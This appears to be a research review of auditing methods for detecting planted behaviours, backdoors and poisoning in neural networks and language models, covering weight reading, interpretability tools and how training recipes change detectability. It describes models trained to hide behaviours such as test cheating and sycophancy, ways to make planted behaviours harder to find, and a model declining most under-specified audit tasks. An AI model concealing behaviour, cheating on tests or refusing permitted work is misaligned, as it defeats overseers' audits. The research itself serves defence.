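### Access to weights and the ability to compute

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested Astra with a calculator. They trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients and planted a relationship in some of them, such as a laboratory value that raises the risk of death only above a certain level. Astra had to write a simple formula that reproduced the network's predictions. A relationship counted as recovered if it appeared in the formula with the right sign and at least half its true strength.

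| Weights in the network | Weights in the prompt, no tools | Calculator with the weights | Calculator with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | – |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | – | – |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 38,401 | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Without tools, Astra became unreliable once a network had a few thousand weights. With a calculator, it succeeded every time, whether it had the weights or could only query the network's predictions.

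Even without tools, Astra did read the weights of very small networks. In two networks with 105 weights each, Liu and Yang reordered the hidden units and reversed the signs of the weights into and out of half of them. This changes the list of weights but leaves the function the same. Astra found the same relationships as before, at almost the same strength.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. When Liu and Yang asked Astra to find groups of patients with distorted predictions, or to repair such distortions, it declined 17 of 21 times, mostly on the grounds that the task had no unique answer. After they added a paragraph telling it to make reasonable choices and continue, it declined none of 24 times. A low score in this kind of test can therefore reflect the prompt more than the model's ability.

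Liu and Yang conclude that auditing these networks depends on computation and suitable instructions, not on access to the weights. A short script with access only to predictions also found a distorted group in under a second, although it put the age limit at 70, while Astra correctly put it at 65. Liu and Yang wrote the script knowing what kind of group to look for.

This conclusion may not extend to backdoors. The clinical networks have at most 20 inputs and their predictions change smoothly, so a modest number of queries reveals most of what they do. A language model accepts an enormous number of inputs, and the queries may never include the trigger. Even for small networks, the number of queries matters. Liu and Yang cite a study by Nusrat and Nusrat in which Opus 5.5 found planted flaws in 16 of 18 small radiotherapy-planning networks from the weights alone, but did worse when it had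 a limited number of queries instead of the weights.

### Results on language models

The evidence so far comes from networks with at most about 127,000 parameters. Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could find a poisoned language model by reading its weights. They trained models with 190 million parameters on ordinary text and poisoned some of them to produce gibberish after a keyword. Astra received the weights of one clean and one poisoned model as text files and had to say which was poisoned, without running code and with a 50% chance of guessing correctly. They set similar tasks using adapters for a model with 0.8 billion parameters, and also gave all the tasks to Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model than Astra.

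| Task | Astra | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 |
| Model poisoned after training | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 |
| Adapter with a malicious persona | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two reasoning settings | At chance |

Guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time, so the second result doesn't show that Astra can detect this kind of poisoning. Guessing would get at least 23 of 32 right only about 1% of the time, but those 32 attempts used only four different pairs, made from two malicious and two harmless adapters, so the result may not hold for other adapters. The perfect score may not hold for other pairs either, because Astra was repeatedly telling the same poisoned model from the same clean one.

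Astra gave the same reason in all ten runs. A few special tokens that rarely occur in normal text had trained embeddings in the poisoned model but looked untrained in the clean one. Astra mistook these tokens for the trigger. Goworek and colleagues think training on the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary, changed their embeddings. If so, an attack that produced ordinary-looking text might not leave this trace. Astra did not find the trigger or describe the malicious behaviour on any task.

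These models still have planted behaviours, so they are model organisms. Takehi's team worked on an ordinary model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, with a fault that nobody had planted. It often repeated its reasoning until it ran out of space. After Astra changed 0.016% of the model's weights, the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

This is a substantial result on real weights, but Astra also used Python and examined the model's answers, rather than reading the weights alone. The Russian news article *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026) reports that the share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33.1%. The same method did not significantly improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely got stuck in loops. The edit therefore seems to have removed an obstacle to skills that Qwen already had. Critics cited by Goworek and colleagues say the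 gain is much smaller with other text-generation settings.

Takehi's team also ran a test with weights alone. According to Ahmed's account, Astra could not tell from the weights which of two language models was sycophantic. It succeeded once it could inspect their attention patterns, which requires running the models.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) is a benchmark of 42 tasks on networks that include language models with up to 7 billion parameters. In its ten reading tasks, the model being tested may do calculations on a network's weights but may not run the network. *WeightBench* reports average reading scores of 0.93 for GPT-6.1-sol and 0.74 for Opus 5.5, out of a maximum of 1. These averages combine different kinds of network and are not broken down by size, so they don't show how well either model can read a language model with 7 billion parameters. The paper claims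 only that the best models can read small networks.

Results are weaker on the repair tasks, many of which concern language models. The repair score depends on how much an edit improves the target behaviour, how much it damages other abilities, and how much of the editing allowance it uses. For example, an edit that achieves half of the possible improvement, lowers other abilities by 10% and uses the full allowance scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Opus 5.5 averaged 0.40 on the 13 tasks, and GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.57 on the nine it attempted. The Claude models did no better than guessing when they had to tell whether a network lacked an ability or merely had it blocked. All these scores are lower bounds, because runs that the benchmark's automatic checks flagged as possible cheating count as zero until someone reviews them.

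The specially trained oracle has no results on language models. Kabra and colleagues estimate that feeding in every row of weights becomes impractical beyond a few million parameters, so the oracle in its present form could not take in the 190-million-parameter models that Goworek's team gave to Astra. It is not yet known whether it would still outperform hand-built statistics at that size.

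## Trained and training-free tools on language models with a known hidden rule

Auditors can also run a suspect model and examine its activations or gradients, instead of reading its weights. Researchers can score tools for this on model organisms, because they know which behaviour they planted. But a model may reveal its planted behaviour when asked the right question, so an auditor with a tool may succeed even if the tool adds nothing. To measure what a tool adds, researchers need a black-box baseline, an auditor who sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

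In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark around this problem, which they call the elicitation confounder. They control how much each model reveals and give every tool the same examples. They found that gradient-based methods beat the black-box baseline but SAEs did not.

### How the benchmark works

Zhong's team fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B to produce 720 models. Each makes yes-or-no decisions about whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film or whether a request violates a policy. Every input has ten fields, five numerical and five with two possible values, such as new or used. Each model follows its own randomly drawn decision tree, which uses one to four of the fields.

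The models fall into three groups of 240, which differ in the explanations they learned to give:

- Models with faithful explanations follow each answer with the fields and thresholds that produced it.
- Models with no explanations learned only to answer yes or no.
- Models with unfaithful explanations give the right answer but justify it with a different tree, which shares no fields with the real one.

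The investigating agent, GPT-5.1, sees ten inputs with the model's decisions and usually the output of one tool on the same inputs. It writes a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 new inputs. The score is the percentage of the model's decisions that GPT-4.1 predicts correctly. A second score, F1, compares the fields named in the rule with the fields the model uses.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

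0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision to someone who already has everything else. If a faithful explanation reveals the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help a perfect predictor. A real agent can still benefit from a tool that adds no new information if the tool helps it reason about the examples.

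### One model from rule to score

One of the car-buying models decides by fuel economy alone. Among the ten examples, it output yes for the four cars with 25 to 30 miles per gallon and no for the six with 35 or more. The tool gave fuel economy an average importance of 20.7, with horsepower next at 9.8. GPT-5.1 concluded that the model outputs yes at 32 miles per gallon or less.

GPT-4.1 then applied this rule to the 90 other cars. It predicted yes for a white 2019 Toyota with 25 miles per gallon, for instance. It was right on 97% of the cars. The examples don't show where between 30 and 35 the threshold lies, which may explain the few mistakes.

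The agent in this example was an improved version that also received candidate rules and the model's continuations of "yes, because" or "no, because". When one field's gradient score was more than 1.5 times the next highest, the agent added that field to the phrase, so the model only had to fill in the value. The continuation that gave the mpg as 35 therefore doesn't show that the model revealed its rule. In one case where no field met this threshold, the model gave no reason.

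A harder model used colour, horsepower and drivetrain. The tool correctly ranked these three fields highest, but GPT-5.1 left out horsepower and its rule scored only 75%. F1 partly separates what the tool found from what the agent used, since naming two of the three fields and no wrong ones gives 0.8.

### Results by tool

Plain gradients measure how sensitive the difference between the model's "yes" and "no" scores is to each input token, and the researchers add up the results for each field. Relevance patching (RelP) does the same with a modified gradient calculation. The logit lens converts intermediate activations into predicted words, and token similarity compares activations with word embeddings. These four tools are training-free. The SAE tool and circuit tracing both use trained components. The SAE tool lists the latents with the highest gradient-based scores, along with their published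 descriptions, and circuit tracing uses transcoders.

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over scenarios and tree depths. The last column gives F1 for the models without explanations.

| What the agent gets besides the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (black-box baseline) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
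| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Token similarity | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 62.4 |
| SAE latents (trained) | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing (trained) | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |

When the model's explanations are faithful, asking the model works better than any tool. When they are absent or misleading, RelP leads the baseline by about 4 points and plain gradients by a little under 3. RelP's lead grows to about 10 points when the agent sees only three examples. The lead is much larger for F1 than for accuracy, because finding the right fields is easier than finding every threshold.

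None of the trained tools beats the baseline by more than half a point, but neither do the logit lens and token similarity, which need no training. The results therefore favour gradients, not training-free methods in general. Zhong and colleagues tried four other ways of selecting SAE latents, and all scored within about 2 points of the baseline. An automated search through 78 versions of the agent improved on RelP by only 1 or 2 points.

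### Why the SAEs fail, and how far the gradients' lead goes

Across the two-valued fields in 80 car-buying models, whether a field belongs to the model's rule explains 56% of the variance in RelP's importance scores and 19% for plain gradients, but at most 2.3% for the SAE and logit-lens scores. An SAE latent for BMWs, for example, may fire whenever the car is a BMW, whether or not the model takes the brand into account. RelP and plain gradients identify which fields belong to the rule with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.85, while the SAE scores are at chance.

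This analysis scores an SAE by whether the descriptions of its latents mention a field. Descriptions of the latents that the gradient-based SAE tool selects almost never do, so the SAEs may contain information missing from their labels. Jørgensen and Hansen blamed poor labels for SAEs' weak steering results. The published SAEs were also trained on the original Gemma, not on models with a newly added rule. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, which might have kept the models closer to the original, didn't help.

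The benchmark is also unusually well suited to gradient methods. The correct answer is a list of input fields, each with its own words in the prompt, and gradient methods score exactly those words, whereas a tendency to flatter users has no corresponding field. Like the builders of other testbeds, Zhong and colleagues expect methods that fail on their benchmark to fail on harder audits too, but they don't assume that success will carry over.

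Part of the lead also depends on how well the baseline uses its examples. Zhong's team tested a program that draws 200,000 random decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples and combines their votes. Without using the model's internals, it scores 77.1% when there are no explanations and 78.5% when the explanations are unfaithful, where RelP scores 78.7%. The program has an advantage because it considers only decision trees, which is the form the hidden rule takes. Still, better reasoning about the same ten examples can nearly match the best tool's accuracy in one condition. With unfaithful explanations, RelP is still clearly better at identifying the fields, with an F1 of 75.6% against the program's 70.7%.

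### Language models trained to explain activations

An activation explainer is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. None of Zhong's tools is of this kind. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such explainers on about a million examples. In about 600,000 of these, the explainer had to predict the words before or after the position an activation came from. The rest were yes-or-no questions about texts and questions about a model's instructions.

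The oracle receives an activation v through a placeholder word in its prompt. If h is the oracle's own activation at that word, the new activation is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The formula rescales v to the length of h, so the oracle can process activations of any size. For example, if h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), which has length 5, the formula adds (6, 8).

The oracle was trained only on activations from the original model, and Karvonen and colleagues then tested it on fine-tuned copies. In one test, 20 copies had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The researchers demanded the word from each copy, collected activations while it refused, and asked the oracle for the word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used the model's internals. On a test of hidden instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%.

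The oracle's lead over black-box methods was less consistent. It matched or beat them on two of the three secret-keeping tasks. The best black-box method forces the model to continue from a phrase such as "The secret is". On a fourth task, identifying the kind of harmful advice a model had learned to give, the oracle and an earlier tool that analyses activation differences both scored about 2 out of 5, slightly above the black-box agents.

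Comparing the oracle with an untrained copy of the same language model measures what training adds more directly, because the copy can receive activations in the same way. Karvonen's team fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, then asked about one of them using activations from a prompt that contained only the person's name. Training the oracle raised accuracy from about 5% to 14% on the open models. The trained oracle still gets most answers wrong, and it usually answers even when it is uncertain.

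On ordinary text, it is harder to tell whether an oracle's answers draw on anything beyond the words. An oracle is trained mostly to predict nearby words, so it can reconstruct the text and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. Planted secrets largely avoid this problem because they never appear in the prompt. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tests the published Qwen3 oracles on a wider range of tasks and attributes many apparent successes to text inversion. It also finds that the answers are often too vague to check and the oracles confidently make things up when pressed for details.

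*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) uses better conversational data, activations from several layers and a stronger injected signal, but predicts that a better training task would bring the largest improvements. The starting model matters too. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports that an oracle trained on top of a model with a secret word rarely recovers that word. An auditor without a clean copy of the suspect model may therefore do much worse than Karvonen and colleagues did.

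Natural language autoencoders are instead trained to produce explanations from which the activation can be reconstructed. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether such explanations can also separate true claims from false ones. The true account of an activation won all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations, but only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent accounts of the same activation that contained one, two or four false claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that long training can lower performance on some auditing tasks.

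### Comparing tools in a longer investigation

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour. They then gave activation oracles and SAEs to an agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could also talk to the models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

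| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Text completion without chat formatting, many prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, many prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of the model's answer, many prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with prompts chosen by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box techniques in which a second language model writes many varied prompts. When the agent had to choose its own prompts, these techniques worked no better than conversation.

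The tools that use the model's internals helped on some models and hurt on others, depending on how the researchers trained in the behaviour. Averaged over all the models, the five tools left the success rate almost unchanged from conversation alone. Honesty steering lowered that average a lot, and the other four averaged about 3 points higher than conversation alone.

As in Zhong's results, whether a tool is trained explains little about how well it performs. Of the five tools, activation oracles and a form of steering that needs no fitting tie for first, each beating conversation alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens help little on any type of model.

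The activation oracle's advantage on the model that opposes AI regulation depends on the baseline. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, 8 with SAEs, 14 with the oracle and 15 with each of two black-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model and 11 others to develop their tools, so these results may overstate how well the tools work on new models.

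However, the comparison is not equal, because the black-box tools could run up to 100 prompts at a time and take hints from the agent, while the SAE and oracle tools returned a fixed report on 50 standard prompts. The agent also struggled to use the evidence it received. In one model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE report pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. The low scores therefore reflect both the tools and the way the agent used them. Zhong's team avoided the unequal access by giving every tool the same ten inputs, but in their harder car-buying example, evidence also went unused.

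The two studies can't show which kind of tool is best overall, because each omits one of the other's strongest tools. Zhong and colleagues did not test activation explainers, and Sheshadri's team did not test gradient attribution.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

None of these studies tests its full ranking of tools on behaviour that wasn't planted. Zhong's models all follow planted trees. Karvonen and colleagues come closest, with an informal experiment on hallucinations, which language models produce without special training. The oracle could detect hallucinations from a single activation, but simple prompting also worked well, so Karvonen and colleagues question whether the oracle is worth the extra complexity for such tasks. This is a reason to doubt that the oracle's lead on planted secrets carries over, but one informal test of one behaviour is weak evidence.

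An error in their training data gave Sheshadri and colleagues an accidental opportunity for such a check. It caused some of their original models to keep going after answering and write the user's next message. An automated search of 11,060 investigation transcripts found this in about 20% of them. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments, but did not report which tools had helped the agent notice the fault. Reporting the fault would not have raised the agent's score, since only the planted behaviour counts as a correct answer.

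## How the way a behaviour is trained in changes how easily it is found

Behaviours that researchers plant in a model organism may be easier to find than those a model acquires in normal training. If so, benchmarks such as Pando and AuditBench overstate how well tools would work on ordinary models, perhaps more for some tools than for others.

### How researchers usually make a model organism

Researchers usually start with a finished chat model and fine-tune it on a small dataset devoted to one behaviour, often called a quirk. Most use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce the training text. The text can be chat transcripts that show the behaviour, or synthetic documents, such as news articles and advertisements, that describe it as an established fact.

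A less common choice is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses two responses to the same prompt. The preferred response y₊ shows the behaviour and the rejected response y₋ doesn't. Training minimises

−log σ(β[(log π(y₊) − log π₀(y₊)) − (log π(y₋) − log π₀(y₋))]),

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives to a response, π₀(y) is that probability before training, β is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss depends only on how much more the preferred response has gained than the rejected one. If the two responses differ only in the behaviour, most of what they share, such as their style, should cancel out. Nothing cancels out in SFT, so the model also learns the style and subject matter of its examples.

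Training on narrow data can leave traces in a model. If every training example is about cake, the model can reduce its error partly by making baking words more likely on every input, because there are no examples on other subjects to penalise this. A model that picked up a false belief about cake during normal training would also have seen a huge amount of text on other subjects, which would have penalised such a shift.

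Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for traces of this kind. Their approach runs the original and the fine-tuned model on the same unrelated texts and averages the difference between their activations:

δ = (1/N) Σ [h_tuned(x_i) − h_original(x_i)].

Adding a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning changed. If δ points towards baking, a model asked for any story might write one about a cake. According to *The Model Organism Lottery*, this was often enough to reveal the planted behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, saw similar traces in two models that had learned false facts about cake from synthetic documents. When they computed δ on general web text and decoded it into words, about a quarter of the words were relevant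 to the planted facts, including "Cooking" and "recipe".

Minder and colleagues also found that mixing unrelated data into the fine-tuning set made the behaviour harder to find. As *The Model Organism Lottery* recounts, one unrelated example for every ten about the behaviour was enough. Later results are less encouraging about mixing as a simple way to make model organisms more realistic.

### Seven recipes with the same strength of behaviour

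*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski et al.) tests how much the training recipe matters, using 61 models trained from two small language models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Each model has one of three harmless behaviours: it treats eight false facts about baking cakes as true, favours Italian dishes when discussing food, or brings up submarines when discussing the military.

Six of the recipes fine-tune a finished model on transcripts, documents or preference pairs, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, is meant to be more realistic. OLMo's developers published all its training data, so Szablewski's team could repeat its normal preference-training stage with less than 2.5% of the roughly 380,000 preference pairs altered. The aim was to imitate original data that happened to favour the behaviour.

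A fair comparison of training methods needs models that show the behaviour equally often. Suppose one method produces a model that mentions submarines in 90% of its answers about the military, and another produces one that does so in 30%. If a tool detects the behaviour only in the first model, the cause may be the behaviour's frequency rather than the training method. Sheshadri and colleagues did not control for this in AuditBench, so the differences they found between training methods may partly reflect how often each model showed its behaviour.

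Szablewski's team adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the recipes gave similar rates on prompts about the relevant subject. The table shows the results for OLMo on new prompts, excluding the submarine models trained on documents.

| Behaviour | Rate before training | Rates across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| False facts about cake | 3.2% | 23.4–30.6% |
| Italian food | 3.0% | 9.2–14.5% |
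| Submarines | 20.7% | 74.9–80.5% |

Fine-tuning a finished OLMo model took between 224 and 13,504 examples to reach rates similar to those of the integrated recipe, which took hundreds of thousands.

Models that show a behaviour at the same rate can still differ in other ways. An investigator could often guess the behaviour of the document-trained OLMo submarine models from ordinary outputs alone, so Szablewski's team left these models out of the main results. In the remaining models, the behaviour appeared in at most 1% of answers to unrelated prompts.

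### How the four methods are scored

Szablewski's team used four methods to look for the behaviours, mostly on the difference between the trained model's activations and the original's:

- An activation oracle describes the difference in words. A language model that doesn't know the behaviour reads the descriptions and makes a guess, and the score is the percentage of correct guesses.
- Activation steering adds δ to the model's activations while it answers 20 unrelated prompts. A language model compares the answers with unsteered ones and guesses the behaviour, and another rates the guess from 1 to 5.
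- For the logit lens, the score is the total probability that it gives to relevant words among its top 100, averaged over positions in the text.
- The Jacobian lens works in the same way but corrects for how representations change from layer to layer.

For example, if the logit lens gives "submarine" a probability of 0.12 and "naval" 0.05 at one position, and no other word in the top 100 is relevant, that position scores 0.17. For both lenses, the judge already knows the behaviour when it picks out the relevant words, so the task is easier than an audit. The oracle and steering scores depend on a guess by someone who doesn't know the behaviour.

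The researchers also tried SAEs on the Gemma models, but left the scores out of the main results because they were hardly distinguishable from noise. On unrelated prompts, only one of 12 models scored above the noise level, by a small margin.

### How much the recipe changes the scores

The logit-lens scores for the OLMo submarine models varied widely, even though the models showed each behaviour about equally often. Each score is from the best of the three layers tested.

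| Recipe | Probability of relevant words |
|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.034 |
| DPO on a finished model, mixed data | 0.095 |
| DPO on a finished model, unmixed | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, mixed data | 0.162 |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 0.687 |

The highest score is about 20 times the lowest. A researcher who tested the logit lens only on the last model would conclude that it works very well, while one who tested it only on the first would have much less reason to trust it.

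The integrated recipe gave roughly the lowest or second-lowest oracle and steering scores for every behaviour and both base models. The logit lens may be an exception, because integrated DPO had the highest score of any recipe for Italian food, at 0.024. However, this score comes from layer 7, where Szablewski's team say readings for this behaviour did not rise above the noise.

The ranking of the other recipes changed with the behaviour, the method and sometimes the base model. When the researchers retrained the submarine models on examples written entirely by a language model, the behaviour became harder to find, although it occurred about as often. Changing the order of the training examples made little difference, but the researchers tested this only on the cake models, which were hard to interpret under any recipe.

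Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the behaviour. In eight comparisons of OLMo models, it lowered the oracle's accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and made almost no difference in four. Matching the models for strength of behaviour may explain why these results are less consistent than those of Minder's team. A diluted dataset usually needs longer training to produce the same behaviour. To match the other cake models, the mixed DPO recipe used 13,504 examples, half of them about cake, while the unmixed one used 2,688. The mixed model therefore saw about two and a half times as many examples about cake. If earlier tests did not compensate for dilution, mixing may have hidden the behaviour partly by weakening it.

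### Learning the behaviour from another model

Distillation hid the behaviours better than mixing did. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. Szablewski's team gave each trained model prompts on the relevant subject and used its answers to fine-tune a clean model of the other architecture. They then matched each student's behaviour to its teacher's. The table shows the activation oracle's average accuracy.

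| Models | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| All seven recipes, no distillation | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained by DPO after release | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO teachers | 4.8% |

A student of an ordinary DPO teacher is therefore at least as hard to interpret as a model trained with the integrated recipe, and much cheaper to make. Szablewski's team suggest that artificial training data gives the original model organisms an unnatural style, and that students don't inherit it because they learn from the teacher's normal answers.

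This explanation doesn't easily account for another result. Some teachers had no special training and showed the behaviour only because of an instruction in their prompt. Their students also learned from a model's own answers, but the oracle found the behaviour in them unusually often. These students are harder to compare with the others because some showed the behaviour more often on unrelated prompts or revealed it in ordinary conversation.

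A benchmark also can't separate good tools from bad ones if they all score close to zero. When Szablewski's team checked how often the oracle's answers seemed to match the wrong behaviour, they found rates of up to 6.4% in one layer of OLMo. Students of DPO teachers may be realistic models, but their average scores are in the same range.

### Checking more than the planted behaviour

Wang and colleagues approach the problem from a different direction. They argue that a good model organism should still resemble the model it came from, and they propose three goals for checking this:

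1. The model shows the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and not when it is absent.
2. It keeps its general abilities. They measure these with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, in which a language model grades chat answers.
3. Its outputs and activations look natural. A judge tries to tell its solutions to maths problems from the original model's, and another checks whether δ reveals the planted behaviour.

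They convert the measures for the second and third goals to a scale on which 1 means the model is indistinguishable from the original. For the maths solutions, if the judge identifies the right model a fraction d of the time, the score is 2(1 − d), capped at 1. A judge who is guessing will be right about half the time, which gives a score of 1, while one who is right 77% of the time gives a score of 0.46.

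Using these measures, Wang's team re-examined 80 of the Pando models that decide whether to buy a car. These models had kept 86% of the original model's chat score, but their naturalness score on maths solutions was only 0.47. The team then trained new models on the same 80 rules with DPO, requiring at least 95% accuracy on each rule. The new models averaged a naturalness score of about 0.88 and kept about 94% of the original model's chat score.

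Mixing in ordinary data made some models less natural. In the few Pando models trained with added chat or web data, the judge could recognise the maths solutions at least 96% of the time. The models with added web text also lost over a third of their chat score. Wang's team found a related problem in medical models they trained. After they added chat examples with many bullet points, one group of models used bullet points in 11.1% of its solutions to maths problems, compared with 1.5% for the original model. They recommend against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to.

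### General ability and what the logit lens shows

Wang's team then asked whether tools work differently on models that have kept more of their general ability. Simply comparing the original Pando models is misleading. Those with better MMLU and chat scores were easier to audit with every tool that used a language model, but they were also easier for an auditor whose only information about the model was ten of its decisions. The model's general ability couldn't have helped that auditor.

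The link between a model's ability and audit success came from how simple its rule was. Some decision trees with several branches reduce to a single test, such as whether the car is used. Simple rules are easier to work out and also do less damage to the model during training. The link disappeared once the researchers controlled for simplicity.

Comparing the old and new versions of each model avoids this problem, because both follow the same rule. Changes in the validation scores explained 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens improved, beyond what tree depth explained. The logit lens tended to improve most where MMLU and chat quality had improved most. In one model, the rule depended strongly on whether the car was a BMW. "BMW" was often far down the logit lens's list in the original version, but near the top in the retrained version when the model rejected BMWs. The auditor's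 accuracy rose from 56% to 76%.

Surprisingly, the more natural models did not hide their behaviour better. Wang's team found the same pattern when they re-ran two of the audits on 19 OLMo models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The logit-lens score had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU and 0.61 with chat quality. Most of this correlation came from the difference between DPO and SFT models, since the DPO models scored higher on all three measures.

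However, the correlation holds only when the logit lens reads the trained model without comparing it with the original. Scores are tiny in that setting. In tests by Szablewski's team, none exceeded 0.001, while comparison with the original model gave a score of up to 0.687. The correlation may therefore make little difference to an auditor, even though it may be real. For the activation oracle, Wang's team found no clear link with general ability, with or without a comparison model.

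### Preference training and model merging

To compare training methods on a more realistic problem, Wang's team trained three biases into Llama-3.1-8B. Depending on the bias, the model recommends aggressive treatment for young patients, low doses for Asian patients, or a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, regardless of the medical evidence. Of 603 candidate models, 163 met the standards for showing the bias with the targeted patients and not with others.

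They also tried merging, which moves a trained model part of the way back towards the original. Every weight becomes

W = (1 − q)W_original + qW_trained.

If a weight was 2.00 before training and 2.10 afterwards, q = 0.8 gives a merged weight of 2.08, which keeps 80% of the change. The researchers can choose q by testing a few values without training again.

The table shows how much of the original model's accuracy on general medical questions each method preserved.

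| Planted bias | SFT | DPO | DPO with merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young patients, aggressive treatment | 74% | 88% | 92% |
| Asian patients, low doses | 89% | 99% | 98% |
| Women, rheumatoid arthritis | 79% | 96% | 97% |

DPO clearly did less damage than SFT. Merging helped less. It gave the best average validation score for all three biases, but beat plain DPO by only 0.003 to 0.012. For one model with the age bias, the planted behaviour was about as frequent at q = 0.8 as without merging, but fell below the required level at q = 0.6 or below.

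To work reliably, DPO also needed an extra loss term that directly rewards the preferred response. The standard DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the two responses, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. For example, lowering the log-probability of the preferred response by 1 and that of the rejected response by 3 gives the same loss as raising the first by 1 and lowering the second by 1. Some models trained without the extra term began to repeat a single word. Adding it raised the average rate of the planted age bias from 17% to 63%.

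### Does the order of methods change with the recipe?

Neither study directly tests whether the ranking of tools changes with the training recipe. Szablewski and colleagues rank the recipes under each tool, but the tools' scores use different units, so a steering score of 3 out of 5 can't be compared with an oracle accuracy of 40%. Wang and colleagues analyse how each tool's accuracy changes, but not whether the tools' ranking does.

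The ranking of recipes by difficulty often differs between methods, which suggests that a recipe's effect depends on the method used to look for the behaviour. The best method could still be the same for every recipe. Suppose an oracle finds the behaviour in 60% of attempts with one recipe and 50% with another, while the logit lens finds it in 20% and 30%. The first recipe is easier for the oracle and the second is easier for the logit lens, but the oracle does better on both.

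Among the retrained Pando models, better chat quality went with higher accuracy for the logit lens and, if anything, lower accuracy for RelP, the best gradient method in the original study. Only the logit-lens result remained significant after correction for testing nine tools. If both effects are real, RelP's lead over the logit lens would shrink on models with better chat quality. Wang's team already have accuracies for all nine tools on both versions of the 80 models, on the same scale, so they could compare the tools' rankings without training more models.

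The behaviour may matter as much as how it is trained in. Wang's team gave an auditing agent honesty steering, the Jacobian lens or SAE features, in addition to ordinary conversation with the medical models. All three tools helped the agent find the bias against Asian patients. For the age bias, steering lowered the agent's average score by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5. In one case, the steered model mentioned lithium, which it had not done without steering, and the agent then looked for a bias involving lithium and bipolar disorder and never tested the patient's age.

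### What can serve as ground truth for unplanted behaviour

Both studies use only planted behaviours, so they can't show which training recipe best predicts results on natural ones. A natural behaviour has no training record to check findings against, but researchers can sometimes measure it directly.

Before Wang's team planted any bias in their Llama model, it chose the most aggressive treatment in 29.6% of the questions about young patients and 22.8% of the comparison questions. This could be a small natural bias, but each group had only 50 test questions, drawn separately, so the difference could also come from the questions. One way to measure the effect of age more reliably is to give the model each case twice, changing only the patient's age, and see whether its answer changes. Others could then check an auditor's claim that age was the cause.

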